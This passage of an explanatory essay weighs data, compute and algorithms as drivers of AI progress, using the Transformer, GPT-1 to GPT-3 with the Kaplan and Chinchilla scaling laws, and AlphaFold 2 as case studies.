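The study also has no experiments on data quality and leaves out post-training. Because it counts only FLOP, it doesn't count the gains from methods such as FlashAttention that make the same arithmetic run faster. It therefore addresses why pretraining loss fell, and only indirectly why chatbots improved.

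### Seven times or sixty times

People quote the Transformer's gain in training efficiency as both about 7× and about 60×, and sometimes credit both figures to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated only the 7× figure themselves. They cite the 60× figure from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the Transformer with Seq2Seq, a 2014 LSTM system without attention, on English–French translation. Seq2Seq took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The base Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, but it matched Seq2Seq's quality about 20% of the way through, after about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, so Seq2Seq needed about 61 times as much compute. The same method gives only a 9× gain over GNMT, which was two years newer than Seq2Seq and used attention.

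Ho and colleagues instead compared 103 Transformers with 127 other language models and found that the Transformers' loss was about 5% lower for the same parameters and data. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, the other models would need several times the compute to match this. The team estimated the factor at 7.2× in their preprint and 9.6× in the published version, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5×.

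| Source | Transformer compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq (2014) | 61× |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT (2016) | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues | 127 earlier and rival models | 9.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, loss of 5.3 | 7.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352× |

The three lowest figures are fairly close, but partly by coincidence, since they refer to different tasks and scales. Ho's team gave Transformers and other models the same exponents, so their formula can barely represent a gain that grows with scale. They warn that the Transformer may also have made it easier to use more compute, in which case their figure is too low.

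### Who gets the credit

The translation results favour the algorithm account, but the scaling results lend support to all three accounts. If the transformer's gain was about 77× in 2017 and 352× in 2023, most of its current advantage appeared after its invention, as companies trained bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress comes to only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give hardware. Forethought calculates from the first version's figures that if developers had kept training at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the algorithmic gain would have been 155× instead of 21,400×.

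There is also a case for data, which James Betker, a researcher at OpenAI, put bluntly in a quotation that Willison reproduced on his blog in 2024. Betker said that models trained on the same dataset end up behaving alike, and that architecture and optimizer are only means of delivering compute efficiently to approximate that dataset. This is compatible with a very large role for the Transformer, because the compute-equivalent gain measures how efficiently a design uses compute for this purpose.

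Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide up the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer. They attributed 83% to more parameters, 18% to more efficient use of data and nothing to more data. These percentages don't settle how much the Transformer mattered. It was the biggest architectural change of the decade, but the formula spreads algorithmic progress evenly over time, so the Transformer counts as only two years of average progress.

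In the LessWrong comments on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one reader inferred from the scaling results that better software without more compute would bring only slow progress. Another replied that after two such changes, nobody can know what a third would do.

### Would another architecture have served?

Jack Morris's Freethink essay suggested the LSTM as one of two substitutes for the Transformer. If Gundlach's exponents are even roughly right, an LSTM would need hundreds of times the compute to match a modern Transformer.

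State-space models are a better candidate. They also keep a running summary, but update it with a simple linear rule, so a computer can work out the effect of many updates at once. Morris doesn't name the project that matched BERT on the same data, but *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) fits the description. It describes models of about 350 million parameters, trained on the same text as BERT and scored on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

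| Design | GLUE average after 11 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| BERT, with attention | 83.3 |
| State-space layers in place of attention | 77.2 |
| State-space layers with gating | 83.3 |

Replacing attention without other changes lowered the score by six points. The model caught up only when Wang's team added gating, in which one signal multiplies another. After training on 29 billion tokens, the gated model and BERT both scored 84.8. The same data gave different results with different designs, which counts against the idea that only the dataset matters. The model couldn't write text, because the team built it only for reading.

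Better evidence for Morris's view came three years later. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer et al., 2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. The 672 models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same filtered web text with the same recipe. Their training compute ranged from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which covers the scales that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation. Throughout this range, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute.

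The reason seems to be that attention compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation on the 8,192-token passages Beck and colleagues used for training. The xLSTM avoids these comparisons, so the same compute budget can train a model with more parameters. Among the best models for each budget, an xLSTM and a Transformer of the same size had about the same loss.

The xLSTM's lead would probably be smaller against the best current Transformers. The baseline was a plain 2023 design without mixture of experts, and FLOP counts don't show how fast either model runs on real chips. The team also has a stake in the result, since it includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several members work at NXAI, the company behind the xLSTM. But the result shows that a recurrent network can keep up with a Transformer at scale.

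The xLSTM, however, isn't much like the LSTM that the Transformer replaced. Its recurrent layers train in parallel and alternate with simple feed-forward layers like the Transformer's. State-space models also train in parallel, as did ConvS2S, which came within about two BLEU points of the base Transformer on English-to-German translation in 2017. Other mechanisms may therefore have been able to replace attention, but probably only in designs that suit parallel chips.

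Good alternatives to the Transformer took years to appear. State-space language models arrived about five years after it and the xLSTM about seven, and both borrowed from what researchers had learned by training Transformers. Without the Transformer, researchers might have found these alternatives sooner because they would have needed them, or later because they would have had less to borrow.

No alternative has displaced the Transformer. According to TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026), almost every leading model released in 2026 still contains one, often with mixture of experts. That could be because it is the best design or because people have spent a decade building chips and software around it. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has bet that another architecture will bring as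 big a gain as the Transformer brought over the LSTM. Such an architecture may be hard to spot. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention of this kind can look modest in a small experiment, or even do worse than the old method, and show its value only after someone pays for a large one.

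## GPT-1 to GPT-3 and the scaling laws

Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI built three language models, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on almost the same Transformer design. They are an obvious example for anyone who credits compute, because GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT and could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. However, the training text also changed a great deal over those two years.

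### From books to the web

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little further on labelled examples for each of 12 language tasks, such as answering exam questions about a passage. It beat the best published results on nine of the tasks.

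The team also removed or replaced one component at a time and averaged the scores on eight tasks. The complete system averaged 74.7. Without pretraining on books, the same network averaged 59.9, and with an LSTM in place of the Transformer, the system averaged 69.1. Pretraining therefore added about 15 points and the Transformer about 6. The 15 points can't all be credited to data, because skipping pretraining removed both the books and a month of computing on eight graphics cards. The LSTM had only one layer, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage.

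For GPT-2, OpenAI wanted more varied text. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, was far larger than any corpus in use, but much of it was unintelligible. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least 3. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents. The team trained networks of four sizes on it and measured their perplexity (lower is better) on other text without further training.

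| Parameters | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 99.8 | 46.5 | 18.3 |
| 117 million (GPT's size) | 35.1 | 65.9 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 8.6 | 35.8 | 17.5 |

Each larger network did better, although all were trained on the same text. Even the largest was still improving when the team stopped training it, so in 2019 compute was scarcer than text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole paragraph to guess its last word, a network of GPT's size was already far ahead of the earlier record. The broader training text probably explains much of that lead, but the record dated from 2016, so better methods must have helped too.

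Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, returned to Common Crawl for GPT-3, this time with a filter. They trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw web pages, and mostly kept the pages that resembled the better sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They also sampled the better collections more often relative to their size. WebText2, an enlarged WebText, made up about 4% of the tokens collected but 22% of the training mix.

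Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They gave the models tasks in the prompt, sometimes with a few dozen worked examples. The largest model correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA test without examples and 71.2% with them. Both scores beat those of specially trained systems that also had to answer from memory. On another test, Natural Questions, it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a much smaller model trained for the task.

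### What changed between the models

| | GPT (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Source of text | Unpublished books | Web pages linked from Reddit | Filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, Wikipedia |
| Distinct tokens used in training | About 1.2 billion | About 9 billion | About 240 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.3 × 10^19 | A few times 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
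| Longest passage (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Main design changes | Transformer that only predicts the next token | Normalisation before each layer, rescaled starting weights, larger vocabulary | Sparse attention in alternate layers |

The token counts for GPT and GPT-2 are estimated from file sizes, at about 4.2 bytes per token. The count for GPT-3 is based on how often its training run sampled from each collection.

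From GPT-1 to GPT-3, compute grew about 3,800-fold, parameters 1,500-fold and distinct text 200-fold. The number of tokens processed grew only about 2.5-fold, because GPT-1 was trained on its books 100 times over, while GPT-3 was trained on most of its text no more than once. Nearly all the extra compute therefore went into training a bigger network, and the extra text replaced repeated passes over the same text.

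The design changes were small by comparison. Sparse attention saves computation by comparing each token with only some of the others. Moving the normalisation step was more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues' ablations later showed. Brown and colleagues deliberately left out newer ideas, such as training a network to fill a gap using the words on both sides. They called the field's recent algorithmic innovation "enormous" and thought it would very likely have improved GPT-3.

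### Kaplan's scaling law

Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published a formula for what more compute would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of WebText2. When they chose the best model size for each budget and had plenty of text, the loss followed

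L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. With 364 petaflop/s-days, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3, the formula gives a loss of about 1.98, or a perplexity of 7.2. With the full 3,640, it gives 1.76, or a perplexity of 5.8. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. The gains are small but very predictable, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a large training run. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

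Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between network size and training tokens. With ten times more compute, a developer should make the network about five times larger and use only about twice as many tokens. They concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this conclusion seems to contradict Kaplan's own exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6% when data is scarce, while doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5% when size is the limit. A developer with limited compute still gains more from size because a larger network needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

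The exact shape of the network mattered little. A Transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which is evidence that scale mattered more than small changes to the architecture. The type of architecture still mattered. LSTMs trained on the same text matched Transformers on the early tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their advice would eventually fail. It called for the number of training tokens to grow with compute C as C^0.26, but they estimated that it had to grow as C^0.54 to keep large models from overfitting. They expected the two requirements to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took more than a third of that compute within months.

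### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models too big. They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that Ho's team later adapted, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer can cut the network to a quarter of its size and train it on four times as much text for the same compute, which raises A/N^α and lowers B/D^β. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction would raise one term by as much as it lowers the other.

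If α and β are about equal, the best N and D both grow with the square root of compute, so with ten times more compute, the network and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger. The team estimated the exponents in three ways and got 0.46 to 0.50 for parameters and 0.50 to 0.54 for tokens. To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher.

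| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, as 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla outperformed all the other models across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The comparison with Gopher is slightly uneven because Chinchilla used about 17% more compute by this formula, but it also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which used about 45% more than Chinchilla.

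Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why Kaplan's result differed from theirs. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split shifts somewhat with scale. His team had also trained every model for the same number of tokens and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. Training procedures lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to be that short.

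Chinchilla's ratio was 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3's compute should have been used to train a network of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI had only about 500 billion tokens after filtering, so following the rule would have required twice as much text or repeated passes through the same text.

### An algorithmic advance or a data advance

Chinchilla can support either account. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as algorithmic progress, because the gain came from dividing the same compute differently between parameters and tokens, without a new network design. On this view the split is a training setting, like the learning rate, and DeepMind found a better value for it.

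*EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of ways to make language models more efficient, instead says that Chinchilla's "extra training data gave it an edge". This is also true, since Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues thought larger, high-quality datasets would play a key role in any further scaling.

Chinchilla's finding counts as an algorithmic gain for 2022 because it concerned the training procedure. It also showed that text was scarcer than developers had believed, which suggests that the bottleneck had moved towards data. Developers have since gone well past Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, probably because a small model is cheaper to run once it is trained.

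### What OpenAI was betting on

OpenAI trained the first GPT on one machine with eight graphics cards, using about 5 gigabytes of text. When it released the model, it wrote that this left a lot of room for improvement through the "well-validated approach of more compute and data". The GPT-3 paper's contributions list credits Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, with advocating early for scaling models of this kind, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would bring further gains.

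Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has described the bet in most detail. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, about an internal document he had called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new methods matter little and that only a few things matter much. He listed seven:

- the amount of raw compute
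- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working at very large scale
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counts as two items and which keep the numbers in the network stable

Only two items on the list, the amount of compute and the length of training, are plainly about compute. Two others are about data and three are about the algorithm, so the list is less one-sided than its title. It is closer to a claim that simple versions of the other inputs are enough, as long as none of them limits the model.

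Amodei also gives data a large role in his account of GPT-2. He recalls that models trained on narrow collections, such as the fiction used for GPT, didn't do well on other kinds of text and began to generalise only when OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the internet. The WebText results are consistent with this, but OpenAI changed the size of the network at the same time.

He was speaking years after the events, and his company depends on scaling. He dates the document to 2017 but also says that GPT, which appeared in June 2018, had just come out. He didn't claim to have been certain, and put the odds in 2019 at about 50/50. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said the idea had seemed very unlikely at the time, and that the early measurements came from models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. In an earlier interview with Patel, he said that nobody really knew why scaling works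 and that it was almost entirely an empirical fact.

### Why the shares are hard to separate

The experiments with several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 show what a larger network and the compute to train it add when the text is fixed. OpenAI ran no matching experiment that gave GPT-3's text to GPT and GPT's books to a network of GPT-3's size. Another formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of the answer:

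L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

It gives the loss for N parameters and D distinct tokens if training continues until the model stops improving on new text. Putting in the sizes of GPT and GPT-3 gives these losses:

| | 1.2 billion tokens (as for GPT) | 240 billion tokens (as for GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 2.91 | 2.73 |
| 175 billion parameters | 2.69 | 1.68 |

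The larger network alone lowers the loss by 0.22 and the extra text alone by 0.18, but together they lower it by 1.23. About two-thirds of the gain appears only when both are present. Shapley values would not show this, because they would credit each change with about half the gain. Compute has no separate share here because both changes need more of it.

These figures are only illustrative. They extrapolate the formula to a network more than 100 times larger than any it was fitted to, and to ten times as much text, and they assume that novels and web pages are equally useful. But the overlap is probably real, because a small network gains little from more text and a huge one overfits on a small corpus.

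The quality of the text is harder still to credit to data, compute or algorithms. Choosing WebText's pages by Reddit votes was an idea that took very little compute. OpenAI then used WebText as an example of good text to train GPT-3's filter, so the 2019 choice shaped most of the 2020 corpus. The gain could be credited to data, because the corpus was better, or to algorithms, because a selection method produced it. Neither the GPT-2 nor the GPT-3 paper compares models of the same size trained on filtered and unfiltered text, so the size of the gain is unknown.

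Engineering also made it possible to train a model of this size. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes, over ten times the memory of each Nvidia V100 card OpenAI trained it on. The team had to split the network across many cards, both between layers and within individual calculations. The contributions list in Brown and colleagues' paper credits people for this splitting, and for saving memory, speeding up the code on the cards and keeping the cluster efficient. This work doesn't appear as a gain in FLOP.

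### How old the ingredients were

| Ingredient | Date | First used in | Age then (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a language model, then fine-tuning it | 2015 | GPT | 3 |
| BooksCorpus, the collection of unpublished books | 2015 | GPT | 3 |
| Nvidia P6000 graphics card | 2016 | GPT | 2 |
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT | 1 |
| WebText links | Up to 2017 | GPT-2 | 2 |
| Nvidia V100 graphics card | 2017 | GPT-3 | 3 |
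| Sparse attention | 2019 | GPT-3 | 1 |
| Common Crawl pages | 2016–19 | GPT-3 | 1 |
| Kaplan's scaling law | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 |

(OpenAI's announcement calls GPT's cards P600s, but the speed it gives fits the P6000.)

Under Wissner-Gross's method, the algorithm explains GPT, but data explains GPT-3, because the web pages GPT-3 was trained on were newer than the Transformer. The method gives opposite answers for two models with nearly the same design, which is a good reason not to rely on it here.

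The dates also suggest that GPT-3 did not have to wait for faster chips. Epoch AI found that DeepMind used more than 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, while GPT and GPT-2 each used less than that. A rich laboratory could therefore have paid for a training run of roughly GPT-3's scale three years earlier. But it would have lacked the filtered text and the software for splitting so large a network across chips, and it would have had little evidence that spending so much on predicting text would be worthwhile.

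## AlphaFold 2

AlphaGo Zero could generate more training data by playing itself, and OpenAI could download more web pages. Data on protein shapes is harder to get, because determining each new shape can take a laboratory months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 still largely solved shape prediction for single proteins in 2020, so people who credit algorithms for AI breakthroughs often cite it.

### The shape of a protein

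A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of residues from a gene is cheap, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive. By 2021 laboratories had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while databases held billions of sequences. Biologists deposit the structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive that opened in 1971.

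In principle, a computer could fold a protein by simulating the forces between its atoms, but such simulations had only worked for proteins of 10 to 80 residues (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*).

Comparing the slightly different versions of a protein found in related species can provide evidence about its shape. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only if the other changes too. Suppose position 12 carries a positive charge and position 80 a negative one in most species, but a few species have the charges reversed. The two are then probably neighbours in the folded protein, even though they are 68 positions apart in the chain. Biologists look for such patterns in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with a row for each related sequence and a column for each position.

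### The 2018 and 2020 contests

Every two years since 1994, research groups have tested their methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet published, and the teams predict those structures from the proteins' amino acid sequences.

*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that the main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of residues that a prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% of its residues within those limits scores 75. A score of about 70 means the overall shape is right, and 90 means the atomic details are right too.

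| Contest | Best entry | Median, all targets | Median, hardest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of all groups | not given | about 40 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold (DeepMind) | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | 92.4 | 87 |

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, those with no detectable relation to any known structure, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked before he knew who the team was that it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

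*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

The contest is close to a natural experiment on the role of data, because every team could download the whole PDB. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018, before the 2018 contest had finished, so two more years of laboratory work can't explain the improvement between its two entries. The program could use newer structures only as templates, the known shapes of related proteins, and these usually make little difference.

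The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because DeepMind used more of the archive the second time. The first AlphaFold was trained on 29,427 proteins, according to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*, while a later reconstruction of AlphaFold 2's training set has about 132,000 distinct structures.

DeepMind also had more compute than university groups, but AlphaFold 2 needed surprisingly little. DeepMind trained each network on 128 TPU v3 cores for about 11 days. Even at the chips' top speed, that comes to less than 10^22 FLOP, under a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The figure leaves out DeepMind's failed experiments, which few university groups could have paid for.

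### The redesigned network

The first AlphaFold was a convolutional network with 21 million parameters. It took summary statistics from the alignment and predicted the distance between every pair of residues. A separate procedure then bent a model of the chain until it fitted those distances as well as it could. The drawback was that the predicted distances could contradict each other. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 20 from C.

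AlphaFold 2 is a single network that goes from the raw alignment to the positions of the atoms. Because DeepMind trained it as a whole, an error in the final structure produces corrections to every part of it. The network keeps two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for each pair of residues, and processes them in three steps:

1. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both tables. In each block, attention (the Transformer's weighted averaging) picks out patterns in the alignment, and these update the pair table. The pair table in turn steers the attention. "Triangle" operations revise the entry for A and C using the entries for A–B and B–C, which pushes the distances towards agreement.
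2. The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. Its version of attention gives the same answer however the protein is turned in space, so the network doesn't have to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein.
3. The network feeds its output back in as input and runs again, three more times. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling.

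DeepMind's team also enlarged the training set without any laboratory work. They trained a first network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences whose shapes were mostly unknown. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from this set and 25% from the PDB. They shortened the chains and thinned the alignments given to the new network, so it couldn't simply repeat the first network's predictions.

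### What the ablations found

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of the network with parts missing and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle operation still produced very accurate structures, but networks with both did better. Recycling helped markedly for little extra training time. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who reviewed the paper for publication, notes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that removing the structure module's special attention hardly changed accuracy as long as recycling stayed, the result that struck him most.

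Jumper and colleagues report that training on the network's own predictions "considerably improves" accuracy, although the design was already highly accurate with PDB data alone. The gain is hard to classify as coming from data or compute, because the extra examples are data that DeepMind made with compute, much as AlphaGo Zero made its games. However, the rules of Go determine who won a game, whereas the only check on a predicted structure was the network's own estimate of its confidence.

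The team also reran the 2020 targets without some of the sequence databases. Leaving out the Big Fantastic Database, a collection of 2.2 billion sequences that DeepMind had helped build, lowered the average score by 0.4 points. Leaving out MGnify, which holds sequences from environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. The two databases largely duplicate each other, but the network needs at least one. Even without both, the average would have been about 82, far above the 2018 result.

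Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, switched off parts of a trained network and tested it on 154 proteins, scoring the results from 0 to 1. When they kept just one of the attention steps that work on the alignment, and no other attention, the median score fell by only 0.089, which they take as a sign that the network relies heavily on evolutionary data. Switching off the plain feed-forward layers lowered the score by about 0.8. These tests show what the finished network depends on, but a network trained without a part might have learned to manage without it.

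### Retraining on a hundredth of the structures

DeepMind didn't release its training code, so an academic group rebuilt the system as *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024). Their version matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy after about 50,000 GPU-hours of training, but it reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time. This made it practical to retrain the network many times on reduced data, without the extra predicted structures.

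lDDT measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby residues. The fully trained system scores about 0.90.

| Training structures | lDDT after a short training run |
|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 |
| About 6,400, from a tenth of the known fold types | 0.68 |
| About 2,000, from a twentieth of the known fold types | 0.57 |
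| 15,400, almost all built from helices | 0.69 |
| 21,100, almost all built from flat sheets | 0.71 |

The network did almost as well when trained on under 8% of the structures as when trained on all of them. Variety mattered more than number, since 6,400 structures from a narrow range of folds gave a worse result than 5,000 chosen at random. But a network trained on almost no beta sheets could still predict roughly where they belonged.

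The first AlphaFold had a median lDDT of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, slightly below what OpenFold reached with 1,000 structures. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design is 100 times more data-efficient than the first AlphaFold's, and that better architecture can matter more than bigger datasets where data is expensive.

The factor of 100 is too high if the first AlphaFold learned from 29,427 chains rather than over 100,000. The factor would then be about 30. The two scores also come from different tests. OpenFold's came from CAMEO, which uses newly released PDB structures, and Bouatta and colleagues note that a random new structure is usually easier to predict than a CASP target. Bouatta and AlQuraishi worked on both the paper that makes the claim and the one that gives this caveat.

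More importantly, the experiment cut only one of the two datasets. Each network still received full alignments from the sequence databases, and alignments contain a lot of information about structure. Earlier methods had used alignments to predict which residues touch, without learning from any known structures. OpenFold's results therefore show that the design needed few structures once it had billions of sequences, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown it would work on molecules without an evolutionary signal.

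### Half a century of public data

The rival account is based on that dependence. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond 100. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 and one of the 2020 targets, DeepMind's first search found only 19 related sequences. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tried several databases and got the biggest rise in the network's confidence from five extra sequences.

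Jumper and colleagues themselves credit "an enormous experimental effort" for the known structures, and also credit databases that the experimental community assembled. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives joint credit to attention-based learning, genomic databases and the PDB, whereas *Starting at Go* calls machine learning the "final and most important ingredient". The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind "for protein structure prediction", according to Science News' *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024). That citation doesn't single out data, compute or algorithms.

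| Ingredient | Date | Age in 2020 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 1971 | 49 |
| Effective statistics for correlated mutations | Early 2010s | 7–10 |
| Attention | 2014 | 6 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 |
| Newest structures used in training | April 2018 | 2 |
| TPU v3 chips | 2018 | 2 |
| Sequence databases, in the versions used | 2017–20 | 0–3 |
| Evoformer and structure module | 2020 | 0 |

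The databases were necessary, but the limiting factor in 2020 was a design that could use them. The other teams had access to nearly the same data and did far worse. Wissner-Gross's dating rules would instead credit data, because attention was six years old and the newest sequences were less than a year old.

AlQuraishi guessed that university researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to reach the same result, and he attributed DeepMind's lead to ideas that had "nothing to do with compute power". That judgement doesn't measure how much DeepMind's budget helped it find those ideas.

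### Where data is the limit now

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It generates coordinates by diffusion, which starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. Hayes and Krishnan note that AlphaFold 3 and the open Boltz models keep the Transformer-based core and the triangle operations on pairs.

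In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found that this newer design improved only modestly on AlphaFold 2 in the 2024 contest. Single-protein predictions had little room to improve because they already match experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. The best individual entry, which slightly beat AlphaFold 3, used AlphaFold's networks with more carefully built alignments.

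Results for RNA were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples. The PDB had only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues counted them, and it released 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. But OpenFold learned a fair amount from 1,000 protein structures, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. RNA may be harder to predict, or its alignments may be less informative.

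More sequencing wouldn't help with antibodies. An antibody and its target don't evolve together as parts of one system, so no alignment can show which of their residues touch. On drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 beat every team in the contest, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. But most of those test cases resembled compounds already in the PDB, and results on new ones were much worse in a separate benchmark.

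Predictions for proteins that can take more than one shape also depend on known examples. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without the alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of those shapes correctly but consistently failed on proteins that switch to a very different fold.

More data is coming for some of these problems. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules in five years, several times the total number of structures in the PDB in 2020. The developers of OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, are arranging to train on drug companies' structures, which will stay private.

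## Newer training text against newer model designs, 2019 to 2025

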